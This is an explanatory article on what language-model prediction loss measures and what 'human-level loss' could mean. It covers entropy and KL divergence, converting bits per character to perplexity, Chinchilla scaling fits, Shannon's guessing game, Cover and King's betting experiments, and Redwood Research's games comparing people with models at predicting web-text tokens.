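# Human next-token prediction and the meaning of human-level loss

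## What prediction loss measures and what "human level" could mean

A language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Developers train these models on very large collections of human writing, adjusting them to give higher probabilities to the pieces that actually came next. The model's average error is its loss, and lower is better. Loss falls in a regular way as developers use bigger models and more text. That regularity appeals to people who forecast advanced AI, and some of them have looked for a loss that would count as "human level".

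People are worse at predicting text than their writing ability would suggest. Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, observe that models with about 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) can rarely keep English coherent beyond a few words. Even GPT-2 XL, twelve times that size, continued a children's story about a bowl of soup with a boy who insists that soup must be "fresh like your daughter". Yet Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, found that a model with 125 million parameters guessed the next piece of web text correctly more often than any person they tested. A model that writes far worse than an ordinary adult can still predict text better than adults do, and the reason lies in what the loss measures.

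### Loss, entropy and KL divergence

A token is a piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In the web text discussed here, tokens average about 4.5 characters. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries for GPT-2.

At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The surprisal of that token is the negative logarithm of its probability. Base-2 logarithms give surprisal in bits, so a token with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with probability one quarter has a surprisal of 2 bits. Natural logarithms give it in nats, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. The loss is the average surprisal over many positions.

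Take the words "She poured herself a cup of", and suppose that in human writing "coffee" follows half of the time, "tea" a quarter and "water" a quarter. A model that gives coffee 1/4, tea 1/2 and water 1/4 has a loss of

0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75 bits.

A model with exactly the right probabilities would have a loss of

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits.

No predictor can average less than 1.5 bits here, because the writer's choice really is uncertain. That floor is the entropy of the text. The other 0.25 bits come from the model's wrong probabilities, and they are the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) between the true distribution and the model. The split holds in general. Write p for the true probabilities and q for the model's:

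loss = −Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q) = entropy + KL divergence.

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p everywhere. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, interpret it as a measure of how easily one could tell the model's output from real text. It is also called the reducible loss, because a better model could remove it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies the entropy term with the Bayes-optimal loss, the lowest loss any predictor could reach given the same preceding text.

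Perplexity and top-1 accuracy are also common scores. Perplexity converts the loss into an equivalent number of equally likely options. It is 2 to the power of the loss in bits, or e to the power of the loss in nats, so the perfect predictor of the cup has a perplexity of about 2.8. Top-1 accuracy is the share of positions at which the predictor's single best guess is right. A predictor can do well on top-1 accuracy and badly on loss. In the cup example, someone who assigns 98% to coffee and 1% each to tea and water has the best possible top-1 accuracy (50%), but their loss is 3.3 bits, about double the 1.58 bits they would get by assigning equal odds to all three.

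The same person, writing instead of predicting, could put "coffee" every time and never produce a sentence that reads wrong. This largely explains the puzzle. As Shlegeris and colleagues point out, a writer needs only one reasonable continuation to be coherent, while a predictor needs good probabilities for all the plausible ones to get a low loss. Attention to features of a text that don't affect its coherence also lowers the loss, and sometimes a low loss requires very broad factual knowledge.

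### Converting between units

Older estimates of how predictable English is, including those from human experiments that began in the 1950s, are in bits per character, while modern losses are usually in nats per token. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) notes that the total information in a text is the same however the text is divided, so bits per token equal bits per character times characters per token.

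In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy of printed English at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. At 4.5 characters per token, the upper end is 5.85 bits per token. Multiplying by 0.693 converts that to about 4.05 nats, and e to the power 4.05 is a perplexity of about 58. The same calculation for the lower end gives a perplexity of about 6.5.

| Bits per character | Bits per token | Nats per token | Perplexity per token |
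|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 5.85 | 4.05 | about 58 |
| 1.0 | 4.50 | 3.12 | about 23 |
| 0.6 | 2.70 | 1.87 | about 6.5 |

A factor of about two in bits per character has become a factor of nine in perplexity. Perplexity also depends heavily on the assumed token length. At 4 characters per token, 1.3 bits per character is a perplexity of 37, and at 5 characters it is 91. Any human perplexity derived from a per-character experiment therefore relies on an assumption of this kind.

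Recent papers mostly report bits per byte. In plain English text a character takes up one byte, so bits per byte is nearly the same as bits per character. *Byte Language Models* (2026) converts a loss in nats per token to bits per byte by dividing by the natural logarithm of 2 and multiplying by the number of tokens per byte.

### Why two losses may not be comparable

Even in the correct units, a model's loss depends heavily on the text it is predicting. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports results for one model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, on many kinds of text. It scored 0.337 bits per byte on computer code, 0.667 on web pages, 1.026 on chat logs and 1.111 on mathematics problems. We can't tell from the losses alone how much of that spread comes from the entropy of the text and how much from the model's error. At least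 0.07 of Chinchilla's 1.111 on mathematics was error, because Jurassic-1, another large model of the time, scored 1.037 on the same problems.

Loss also depends on the amount of preceding text. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced the collection of texts behind those scores, found that models predict tokens late in a passage better than early ones because they have more context. The scores of a person who sees a few lines and a model that sees several pages are therefore not directly comparable.

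Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, consider a model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens. Its loss per token is log V, which is 8 bits for 256 tokens and 15.6 bits for 50,000, even though the model predicts no better in one case than in the other. Per-token losses are safe to compare only when the models use the same tokenizer, as GPT-2 and GPT-3 do.

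The usual remedy is bits per byte, but Schaeffer and Koyejo show that this measure still depends somewhat on the tokenizer, although *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes it as "tokenization-agnostic". A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, untrained models score best with a vocabulary of around 24,000. The tokenizer affects scores even before training because developers build vocabularies from strings that are frequent in real text, so it already encodes some information about the language. With two published tokenizers that each have a vocabulary of 200,000, the scores of untrained models differ by 0.88 bits per byte. This does not estimate the gap between trained models, but it is a reason to distrust small differences between models with different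 tokenizers. A clean comparison between people and models has both predict the same tokens of the same text.

### The scaling law and its floor

Hoffmann and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which they say "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, even if training were perfect. B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text for a finite number of steps. These last two terms together are the reducible loss.

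Their fit gave E = 1.69 nats per token, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Because the exponents are so small, halving the size penalty takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the data penalty takes about twelve times as many tokens.

The figure of 1.69 is an extrapolation to a model of infinite size with infinite data, not a measurement of the entropy of English. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published plot, refitted the same formula and got E = 1.82 instead of 1.69, with a standard error of 0.03. They traced the discrepancy to a fitting routine that had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed, and to the rounding of the published exponents.

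The choice of fit matters more for the reducible loss than for the total loss. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training data, the original fit (with unrounded constants) gives a total loss of 1.92 nats and the refit gives 1.97. The reducible part is 0.23 nats under the original and 0.16 under the refit, so the estimated distance from perfect prediction shrinks by almost a third. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) notes more generally that working with the reducible loss requires an extremely accurate value of E, which is often unavailable.

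The floor also depends on the corpus. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same kind of formula to losses on C4, a different collection of web pages, and its constants imply an E of about 1.87. Extrapolating the formula far is also risky. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that it describes the original data well but predicts the losses of much larger training runs less accurately as the gap in computing power widens.

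Direct estimates of entropy do not settle the matter because they converge extremely slowly as the amount of text grows, as *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes. But any model's loss on a text is at least the entropy of that text, so the lowest loss achieved so far gives an upper bound. For predictions made with 512 bytes of context, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports a lowest loss of 0.638 bits per byte, achieved by Kimi-K2-Base, and an extrapolated minimum of 0.593. The difference is about 0.14 nats for a token of 4.5 characters, and nobody knows how much of it better models could eliminate.

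### Four meanings of "human-level loss"

With these pieces in place, the phrase "human-level loss" turns out to have at least four meanings.

1. The human prediction loss is what a person would score if asked to predict the next token. Shlegeris and colleagues define it exactly as for a model, as the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the person gave to the true next token. Nobody can write out 50,000 probabilities at every word, so any value for it is an indirect estimate.

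2. The entropy of human text is the loss of a perfect predictor. The case for calling this "human level" is that a model with no reducible loss would write exactly as people write. But the "people" in question are the whole population of authors, and no single member of that population could predict all the others perfectly.

3. The indistinguishability threshold is the reducible loss at which a judge can no longer reliably tell the model's text from human text. Barnett and Besiroglu built a forecasting method on this idea. The threshold has no value until one names the judge and the length of text, since a model may pass for human over a tweet and fail over a book.

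4. The last meaning is the loss at which a model does as well as people on tasks such as answering exam questions or writing working programs. There could be a different value for every task, and for every family of models. When Schaeffer and Koyejo compared models that differed in their tokenizer, bits per byte accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in scores on any of four benchmarks.

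These values can lie far apart. Only the entropy's position follows from its definition, and it is the lowest. The human prediction loss must lie above it, but only experiments can show how far. The small models of the opening puzzle suggest that the gap is large, because they predict text better than people do and yet their own writing is recognizably not human within a sentence or two. A model could also match people on tasks before it becomes indistinguishable from them. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model indistinguishable from a skilled human must be at least as competent as one, but they add that an equally competent model need not be indistinguishable. For example, a program can play Go very well and still make moves that no one would mistake for a person's.

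## Letter-guessing and betting experiments since 1951

Claude Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* used people's guesses to measure how predictable English is. He had already estimated about 2.3 bits per letter from tables of patterns up to eight letters long. Phrases and sentences make text more predictable than that, but nobody had tables for them. Shannon turned to English speakers because they know a great deal about the language's statistics, even though they can't write them down. His results therefore depend on the people who guessed as well as on English itself.

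### Shannon's guessing game

The text uses only 27 different symbols, the letters A to Z and the space. A person who knows the text so far guesses the next symbol. If the guess is wrong, the experimenter says so and the person tries again until they get it right. The experimenter writes down how many guesses it took, and they move on to the next symbol.

In one passage of 102 symbols, which began "There is no reverse on a motorcycle", the person got 79 symbols on the first guess and 8 on the second. Only 8 took more than five guesses. In "reverse", the first R took 15 guesses and the V took 17, but the rest of the word was easy. In an earlier version of the game, errors also came mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables.

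The list of guess counts contains all the information in the text. Shannon explained this by imagining that the guesser has an identical twin who always makes the same guesses in the same order. The twin could rebuild the whole passage from the numbers alone. If the next number is 5, for example, the twin's fifth guess is the next letter. The numbers therefore have the same entropy as the text, and they are much simpler to analyse because most of them are 1.

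Write q_i for the share of letters that the person got on guess number i. The two bounds on the entropy are

upper bound = −Σ q_i log q_i

lower bound = Σ i(q_i − q_(i+1)) log i.

Suppose a person gets 80% of letters on the first guess, 12% on the second and 8% on the third. With base-2 logarithms, the upper bound is

0.80 × 0.32 + 0.12 × 3.06 + 0.08 × 3.64 = 0.92 bits.

This would be the entropy if every letter were equally uncertain, with probabilities of 80%, 12% and 8%. Any pattern in where the hard letters fall makes the text more predictable, so the true entropy can't be higher.

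The lower bound comes from arranging the uncertainty as unevenly as the same percentages allow. Suppose that 68% of letters are certain, 8% are a toss-up between two options, and 24% are a toss-up between three. The best possible guesser would get 68 + 4 + 8 = 80% right on the first guess, as before, and would also match the other two percentages. But the entropy is now only

0.68 × 0 + 0.08 × 1 + 0.24 × 1.58 = 0.46 bits.

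The guess counts are the same in both cases, so they can't tell us where between 0.46 and 0.92 the entropy lies.

For the main experiment, Shannon drew 100 samples of fifteen letters from Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian*. He ran a similar test in which the guesser knew about 100 preceding letters. The guesser could consult a dictionary and tables of common letters, letter combinations and words. With 14 letters known, the bounds on entropy were 1.2 and 2.1 bits per character. With about 100 known, the guesser got 80 of 100 letters right on the first try, and the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3.

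The famous range thus depends on 100 letters, probably all guessed by one person. Shannon mentions only "the subject" and thanks his wife Mary and his colleague B. M. Oliver for help with the experimental work. Mary Shannon was the only guesser, according to *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment Using Mechanical Turk* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019). With so few letters, the 80% alone has a standard error of 4 percentage points. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney smooths the data and gets a range of 0.678 to 1.431.

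Shannon also had his guesser work backwards, from the end of a passage towards its beginning. The guesser found this much harder but scored only slightly worse, getting 66 of 101 letters right on the first guess, compared with 70 going forwards.

### Why 0.6 is not a human score

The upper bound holds however badly a person guesses, but the proof of the lower bound assumes an ideal predictor, who always guesses in order of the true probabilities. A person's mistakes can push the computed lower bound above the true entropy. For example, if a text is so regular that an ideal predictor is always right the first time, its entropy is zero. Someone who needs a second guess for half of the letters has q_1 = q_2 = 0.5, and the formula gives a "lower bound" of 1 bit.

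Debowski (2018) therefore allows human guess counts in these formulas only if the guesses are close to optimal. Shannon knew about the problem, but his "rough calculations" suggested that another error more than made up for human mistakes. The formula gives too low a value even for an ideal predictor, because the letters that could come next aren't all equally likely. Levitin and Reingold (1994) later refined both bounds.

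Even if Shannon was right, 0.6 bits is a lower bound on the loss of an ideal predictor. His guesser never gave probabilities, so no loss could be computed for her. To score 0.6 in the most favourable case, a person would have to guess as well as she did and also know, at every letter, whether it was certain or a toss-up. Some later forecasts of advanced AI nevertheless used 0.6 as a threshold for human-level prediction.

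The upper bound is closer to a human score. Suppose a machine received the person's ranked guesses and always put 80% on the first, 7% on the second and so on, using the frequencies from the experiment. Its loss on those letters would average about 1.3 bits. The person might do better with their own probabilities, because they know that a U after a Q is a safer guess than the first letter of a new word. They might do worse if they misjudge how confident to be.

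### Betting on the next letter

Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, obtained those probabilities through betting. A player divides all their capital among the 27 symbols. The bet on the correct symbol pays back 27 times its size, and the other bets are lost. A player who puts a share b of their capital on the correct symbol multiplies their capital by 27b.

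Starting from one dollar, the capital after n letters is 27^n times the product of all those shares. As Tune (2013), in *Information Theory*, writes it out, that product is the probability the player gave to the whole passage. The average loss follows directly:

loss = log 27 − (1/n) log(capital after n letters).

A player with no idea which letter comes next bets evenly, stays at one dollar, and has a loss of 4.75 bits per letter. A player who always puts 40% on the correct letter multiplies their capital by 10.8 at each step and has a loss of 1.32 bits per letter. After 75 letters, this player has about 3 × 10^77 imaginary dollars. In the long run, capital grows fastest when the bets match the true probabilities, so a player who wants to win has a reason to bet in proportion to how likely they think each letter is.

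Cover and King had 12 Stanford students and professors bet on 75 characters from *Jefferson the Virginian*. The players had statistical aids and could read the book up to that point. Each spent about five hours on the passage, or four minutes per character. The best player scored 1.29 bits per character, the worst scored 1.90, and the average was 1.59. In another test, two players bet on 220 characters from a popular psychology book and scored 1.26 and 1.30.

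Later authors cite several different numbers from this experiment. The 1.34 that Tune gives comes from the players' average capital, and it mostly reflects the best player's result, because capital grows exponentially and the winner accounts for almost all of it. If the other eleven had gone bankrupt, the average would have been a twelfth of the winner's capital, for a loss of 1.29 + (log 12)/75 = 1.34.

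*The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) cites 1.25, the score of the 12 players' combined bets. A committee can beat its best member because its members know different things about the passage. *On the entropy of the Malay language* (1981) repeated the betting game in Malay and also found that committees can do better than individuals.

Betting penalizes poor calibration, meaning probabilities that don't match how often the player is right. Suppose one letter has a 95% chance of coming next, with the other 5% spread evenly over the remaining 26 symbols. Betting 95% on that letter gives an average loss of 0.52 bits. A cautious player who bets 80% has an average loss of 0.66 bits, and an overconfident one who bets 99.9% has an average loss of 0.73 bits. All three would make the same first guess, so they would score the same in the guessing game. A player who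 bets everything on one letter and is wrong even once has an infinite average loss, no matter how well they predict the other letters.

All 12 players bet on the same characters, so the difference between 1.29 and 1.90 comes from the players' knowledge, their calibration and some luck, not from the text. The final capital isn't enough to work out how much each contributed.

### The Mechanical Turk experiment

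Other researchers repeated Shannon's game on a small scale and usually got higher numbers. Ren and colleagues list upper bounds of 1.63 and 1.67 bits per character for two guessers in 1968, and from 1.62 to 3.00 for eight guessers in 1998, though the eight saw only about 32 letters of context.

Ren and colleagues then ran the game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They collected 172,954 predictions from 683 people on 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. They also tried the betting game, but most participants gave up before finishing.

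People guessed better as the context grew to 100 characters, where their first guess was right nearly 80% of the time, about the same as for Shannon's guesser. The lowest upper bound the team measured directly was 1.407 bits per character, with 69 characters of context. The choice of text could explain part of the gap from Shannon's 1.3, since he had noticed that people score somewhat worse on newspaper writing than on literary English.

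Sample size also affects the estimates. When Ren and colleagues drew random sets of 100 sessions from their data, the estimates averaged 1.34, and the middle 90% ranged from 1.12 to 1.47. With sets of 1,000, the average was 1.41. Small samples miss some of the rare letters that take many guesses, and those letters add a lot to the entropy, so Shannon's 1.3 may be too low.

Their headline result is lower, at 1.22 bits per character, which they got by keeping only the 1,000 best sessions and extrapolating to unlimited context. Most of the reduction came from the selection, since the same extrapolation from all sessions gave 1.393. Selecting the best sessions makes sense for estimating the entropy of English, because better predictors give a tighter upper bound, but it makes 1.22 a poor estimate of how well people can predict text.

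The team ranked sessions by the average number of guesses, so the top 1,000 probably reflect easy sentences and luck as well as skill. Some may also come from people who looked up the sentences, which the team could not prevent.

### The results as perplexity per token

At 4.5 characters per token, the results convert as follows.

| Result | Bits per character | Perplexity per token | What it describes |
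|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon, lower bound | 0.6 | 6.5 | A floor for an ideal predictor |
| Shannon, upper bound | 1.3 | 58 | One person's guesses with fixed odds |
| Cover and King, combined bets | 1.25 | 49 | A committee of 12 |
| Cover and King, best of 12 | 1.29 | 56 | One person's own probabilities |
| Cover and King, average of 12 | 1.59 | 143 | A typical player's own probabilities |
| Cover and King, worst of 12 | 1.90 | 375 | One person's own probabilities |
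| Ren and colleagues, measured | 1.407 | 81 | Many people's guesses with fixed odds |
| Ren and colleagues, extrapolated | 1.22 | 45 | Selected sessions, unlimited context |

Shlegeris and colleagues round Shannon's range to a perplexity of 7 to 60 per token, and note that their own estimate for people, made at Redwood Research, does not fit it. The bottom of Shannon's range describes an ideal predictor, and the top scores a single guesser using odds calculated afterwards, so the range does not measure human ability. Only the individual betting scores are human prediction losses in the strict sense, and the 12 players' perplexities range from 56 to 375.

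Those scores probably still overstate how well people predict tokens, partly because few readers would spend four minutes on each letter. The letter games also leave out capitals and punctuation, which a token predictor has to get right, and they reveal each word gradually. Someone who would never have thought of "carpet" may get it easily after seeing C, A and R, but a person predicting whole tokens gets no such hints. This makes no difference to an ideal predictor, because the probability of a word is the product of the probabilities of its letters, but people can't do that calculation for words that don't come to mind.

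For decades, people were the best predictors available. In the 1990s, Kontoyiannis asked what made humans "so much more efficient at estimating entropy than machines". In 2019, Ren and colleagues compared their human estimate of 1.22 bits per character with the 1.08 of Transformer-XL, a neural language model tested on Wikipedia text with the same 27 symbols. They suggested that people may not be able to beat computers at predicting the next character. The comparison was only approximate, because the model predicted a different text with several hundred characters of context and gave a probability for every symbol, while the people gave only guesses.

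## Head-to-head tests of people and language models on web text

In 2022, Shlegeris and colleagues ran two online games in which people and language models predicted the same tokens of the same web pages. The letter experiments had never compared people with a neural network on the same text. They did most of the work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that tries to interpret what happens inside language models. The comparison mattered for interpretability because Chris Olah, a researcher in that field, had suggested that models become easier to interpret as they approach human ability and harder again once they pass it. If small models already predict text better than people do, researchers should expect them to contain knowledge about text that the researchers don't have.

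At the time, a commonly cited figure suggested that people were better than GPT-3 at predicting text. In a 2020 presentation, Steve Omohundro gave people a perplexity of about 12 and GPT-3 a perplexity of 20.5. The 12 came from a 2017 paper by Shen and colleagues, whose participants rated sentences from 0 ("clearly inhuman") to 3 ("clearly human") rather than predicting words. The researchers calculated the ratio of 3s to 0s for each language model, fitted a cubic curve relating this ratio to perplexity, and extended the curve far beyond their best model to estimate a perplexity for people. A cubic can bend sharply outside the range of its data, and Shlegeris and colleagues reject the figure mainly because of this extrapolation. At best, it is a guess at the perplexity at which a model's sentences would look human, which is closer to the indistinguishability threshold than to the human prediction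 loss.

OpenAI had also published a human perplexity of 1 to 2 on LAMBADA, a test in which the reader supplies a single word that depends on long context. It cited no source for the number, and such words are not typical of web text.

### The guessing game

Both games used OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web text OpenAI used to train GPT-2. In the first game, players typed the single token they thought most likely to come next. The website showed them the right answer before the next guess, so a wrong guess did not affect later ones. The 60 players were staff and advisers of Redwood and members of a Facebook group called Bountied Rationality. They earned $30 an hour and made 18,530 guesses in total.

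The players got 29% of the tokens right. Some stopped after a handful of guesses, but the 38 who made at least 50 scored only 30%. On the same text, GPT-3 got 56%, and the 125-million-parameter version of GPT-Neo did better than every player. Players couldn't enter line breaks and some other invisible or broken characters on the website, so the team left out the 6.3% of positions where one of these was the right answer.

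The team's original 2022 post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, reported slightly different numbers. GPT-3 scored 49%, and one player beat a different model of 125 million parameters. That player made only 70 guesses, so chance alone could easily have moved the score by five or six percentage points.

Practice made little visible difference. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and they scored 26, 26, 27, 28, 31, 31 and 32%. The standard error for 500 guesses is about two percentage points, so the differences among these seven could be mostly luck. But each score is an average over all of a player's guesses, which would partly hide any improvement towards the end.

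The models might have had an unfair advantage if their training data included the test pages. GPT-Neo and the larger GPT-J were trained on the Pile, which may contain some of OpenWebText. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore compared the models' accuracy on passages from the Pile's training set with their accuracy on held-out passages. GPT-Neo-125M got 48.1% on the training passages and 48.3% on the held-out ones, and GPT-J got 57.9% and 58.0%. If memorization makes so little difference to accuracy, it can't explain much of the gap between people and models.

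Nobody could get close to 100%, so a score of 29% is better than it sounds. One reader who tried the game guessed "sincere" where the text had "congratulations", "deserved" where it had "earned", and "drive" where it had "dedication". A writer could have used any of those words, but top-1 accuracy counts all three guesses as errors. It also counts a model's wrong synonyms as errors, but training gives the model much better information about which synonym is more common in a given setting.

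People scored about the same in two other studies that Shlegeris and colleagues describe. In 1997, Owens and colleagues had eight people compete at filling in missing words against a model built from counts of short word sequences. The people got 26% right, even though they could also see the words after the gap. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) tested 50 people and GPT-2 on a podcast transcript. The people got 28% right, and GPT-2 got 36%.

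That is a gap of 8 percentage points, compared with 27 between Redwood's players and GPT-3. Much of the difference may be because GPT-2 is weaker than GPT-3, and a podcast is not representative of web pages. Goldstein's result does show that people can lose to a language model on ordinary speech, which lacks the clutter of web text.

### How much the tokens themselves hurt people

People do not normally think in tokens. A player might be certain that the next word is a particular surname and still guess wrong, because the tokenizer splits that name into three pieces and the player has to guess the first one. The website rejected entries that were not tokens, which helped a little, but the players had not studied the tokenizer, while a model learns how the tokenizer splits text throughout training.

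To see how much this mattered, Shlegeris and colleagues scored people and models again on whole words only. They kept a token if it began with a space, otherwise contained only letters, and came just before another token that began with a space. The gap between people and models was considerably smaller on the 62% of tokens that met these conditions.

The players still can't have done very well on these words. Their accuracy on whole words must have been below about 47%, because 47% would already account for all of their correct guesses in the main test (0.62 × 47% = 29%), and they surely got some of the other tokens right too.

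Roger, who did most of the analysis, later called people's trouble with tokenization "a big reason" for their low scores. The paper draws a more cautious conclusion because the filter changes other things too. It removes many rare proper names, which models have an advantage in predicting because they have trained on so much text. It may also inflate the scores of players who tend to guess whole words. They have no chance when the right answer is a word fragment, so dropping those positions raises their scores without making them better at prediction.

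Whether the fragments should count depends on the purpose of the comparison. The loss in a scaling law includes every token, so a human loss compared with it must include the fragments too. Whole words are more informative about how well people predict language, and the models' lead on them is smaller than in the headline figures.

### Turning choices between two tokens into a probability

Accuracy does not depend on how confident a player is, so the team built a second game to estimate people's loss. In this game, people compared two tokens at a time. The team could not ask them for 50,000 probabilities at every position, and asking only for the probability of the correct token, such as "tea", would have given away the answer.

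Each round showed up to the first 120 tokens of a web page, followed by two candidates for the next token. One was the actual next token, and the other was sampled from GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model. The player rated how likely each candidate was to be the real one, choosing from eleven options: 1%, 99% and every multiple of 10% in between.

In one example from the website, a local news story from Maggie Valley described a woman with flying squirrels "on the brain". The next sentence began "The marketing director for the", and the player had to choose between "Prairie" and "Hay". Maggie Valley is in Haywood County, North Carolina, so "Hay" is probably the first part of "Haywood". A player who did not know the county, or who took "Hay" for a complete word, would have had little basis for choosing.

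The players' answers can be turned into a loss as follows. Let y be the true token and h(x) the probability that a person gives to any token x. If the person says that x is the real token with 80% confidence, they consider it four times as likely as y. Write this ratio as r(x) = h(x)/h(y). The person's probabilities for all tokens add up to 1, so

Σ r(x) = Σ h(x)/h(y) = 1/h(y).

Adding up the ratios for the whole vocabulary would therefore reveal h(y), the probability that the person gave to the true token. That would still take some 50,000 questions per position, but nearly all of the sum usually comes from a few likely tokens. The team used importance sampling, a standard way of estimating a large sum from a small sample. They drew tokens from GPT-2 small, which produces the likely ones most often, and divided each ratio by the probability of drawing that token, so that the common ones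 did not count too much. With g(x) for GPT-2 small's probabilities, the formula they used is

g(y)/h(y) = the average of r(x) × g(y)/g(x) over the sampled tokens.

The logarithm of the left side is the person's loss at this position minus GPT-2 small's loss. Averaging this difference over many positions and adding GPT-2 small's known loss gives the human loss.

Suppose that a page reads "She poured herself a cup of" and continues with "tea", and that there are only three possible drinks.

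| | Coffee | Tea | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small's probability, g | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The person's probability, h | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Ratio to tea, r | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| r × g(tea)/g | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

The team cannot see the person's probabilities, only the ratios. If GPT-2 small produces coffee twice, tea once and water once, the average of the last row is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/3)/4 = 0.83. So h(tea) must be 0.25/0.83 = 0.30, which is correct. The person's loss here is 1.74 bits, compared with 2 bits for GPT-2 small. (When the sample was the true token itself, the website recorded a tie without asking anything.)

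This version of the formula needs only a few samples when the person and the model mostly agree, because their ratios are then similar and nearly every term is close to 1.

### Rewarding honest answers

The players knew that one of the candidates came from a language model, which complicated the test by giving them a clue. A token that GPT-2 small often produces could be on the screen simply because GPT-2 small produced it.

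When the same person chooses between coffee and water, the pair could have come up in two ways. Coffee could be the real token and water the sample, with a probability of 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15, or water could be real and coffee the sample, with a probability of 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05. A player who knew GPT-2 small's probabilities and wanted to be right should therefore say 75% for coffee. But the method needs the answer to be 86%, because the player considers coffee six times as likely as water to follow the text. In the extreme case, someone who believed that GPT-2 small writes exactly like people would answer 50% every time, and the team would learn nothing about their predictions.

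The team solved this by changing the reward. A player who gives probability p to coffee gets g(coffee) × log p if coffee is right and g(water) × log(1 − p) if water is right. Their expected reward is proportional to

0.15 × 0.50 × log p + 0.05 × 0.25 × log(1 − p) = 0.075 log p + 0.0125 log(1 − p).

This is highest when p = 0.075/(0.075 + 0.0125) = 0.86, as it should be. The player's beliefs about GPT-2 small affect both the chance of seeing the pair and the size of the expected reward, but these effects cancel.

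The players did not have to work this out, because the website told them to imagine that the wrong token had come at random from the whole vocabulary and adjusted the scores so that an answer of 50% always earned zero. Some players still found the scoring hard to understand. One reader complained of losing 400 points on one answer of 30%, and the team replied that this happens when GPT-2 small gives the right token a high probability. The cancellation works only if players try to maximize their expected score, which Shlegeris and colleagues call "a questionable assumption".

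### The estimate for people and its biases

The 54 participants could earn $15 for answering all 120 questions, which took about half an hour. Nineteen people finished a set of 40 questions and eleven finished a set of 80, for 1,640 comparisons. Participants spent about 15 seconds on each question, compared with the four minutes Cover and King's players spent on each letter.

People's estimated perplexity was above 60 per token, and 60 was the top of the range that the team derived from Shannon's bounds. Models the size of GPT-2 small do much better. GPT-Neo-125M, for example, had a perplexity of about 29 ± 11 on held-out passages of the Pile, and the team found that the GPT-2 models had similar results on OpenWebText. A rise in perplexity from 29 to 60 adds about one bit of loss per token. Matthew Barnett pointed out in a comment on the original post that the human estimate does agree with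 later experiments, such as Cover and King's.

The error bars on the human estimate extend two standard errors in each direction and reflect only the choice of the 120 positions. They show how much the estimate might vary if someone repeated the experiment with other texts, not where the true human loss lies. They may be too narrow even for that, because 80 of the 120 positions came from eight web pages, and positions on the same page are probably similar in difficulty. The team also recalculated the results 100 times, leaving out a random half of the participants each time. People still did worse than the models, so a few bad players were not responsible for the result.

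Several biases remain, not all in the same direction. The sampling method tends to underestimate people's loss, because a small sample often misses tokens that a person considers likely and GPT-2 small does not. Suppose the next word is "tea" again, and GPT-2 small gives 50% to coffee, 49% to tea and 1% to cocoa, while a person gives them 30%, 30% and 40%. The person's loss is 1.74 bits. About nine times out of ten, a sample of ten tokens contains no cocoa, and the method then estimates that the person gave tea a probability of about 50%, for a loss of only 1 bit. When the sample does contain cocoa, the estimate rises to 3.9 bits or more, but this is rare enough that the average estimate is still 0.44 bits too low.

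To gauge this error, Shlegeris and colleagues applied the method to models whose loss they already knew. With about 40 samples per position, the estimates were at most 0.5 bits too low, even for a 14-million-parameter model whose true loss was 1.3 bits above that of GPT-2 small. They consider this acceptable because the gap between people and models was much larger. But they had only about 10 samples per position for people, and the error grows as the sample shrinks, so the estimates of human loss could be more than 0.5 bits too low, and correcting them would widen the gap.

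Limiting people to eleven possible answers has the opposite effect. Suppose a person agrees with GPT-2 small that the true token has a probability of 50% and the sampled one 0.1%. They would like to answer 500 to 1, but the strongest answer available is 99%, or 99 to 1. Their term in the average is then 500/99, or about 5, when it should be 1. If the other nine samples at that position each give 1, the average is 1.4, and the person's estimated loss there is about 0.5 bits too high.

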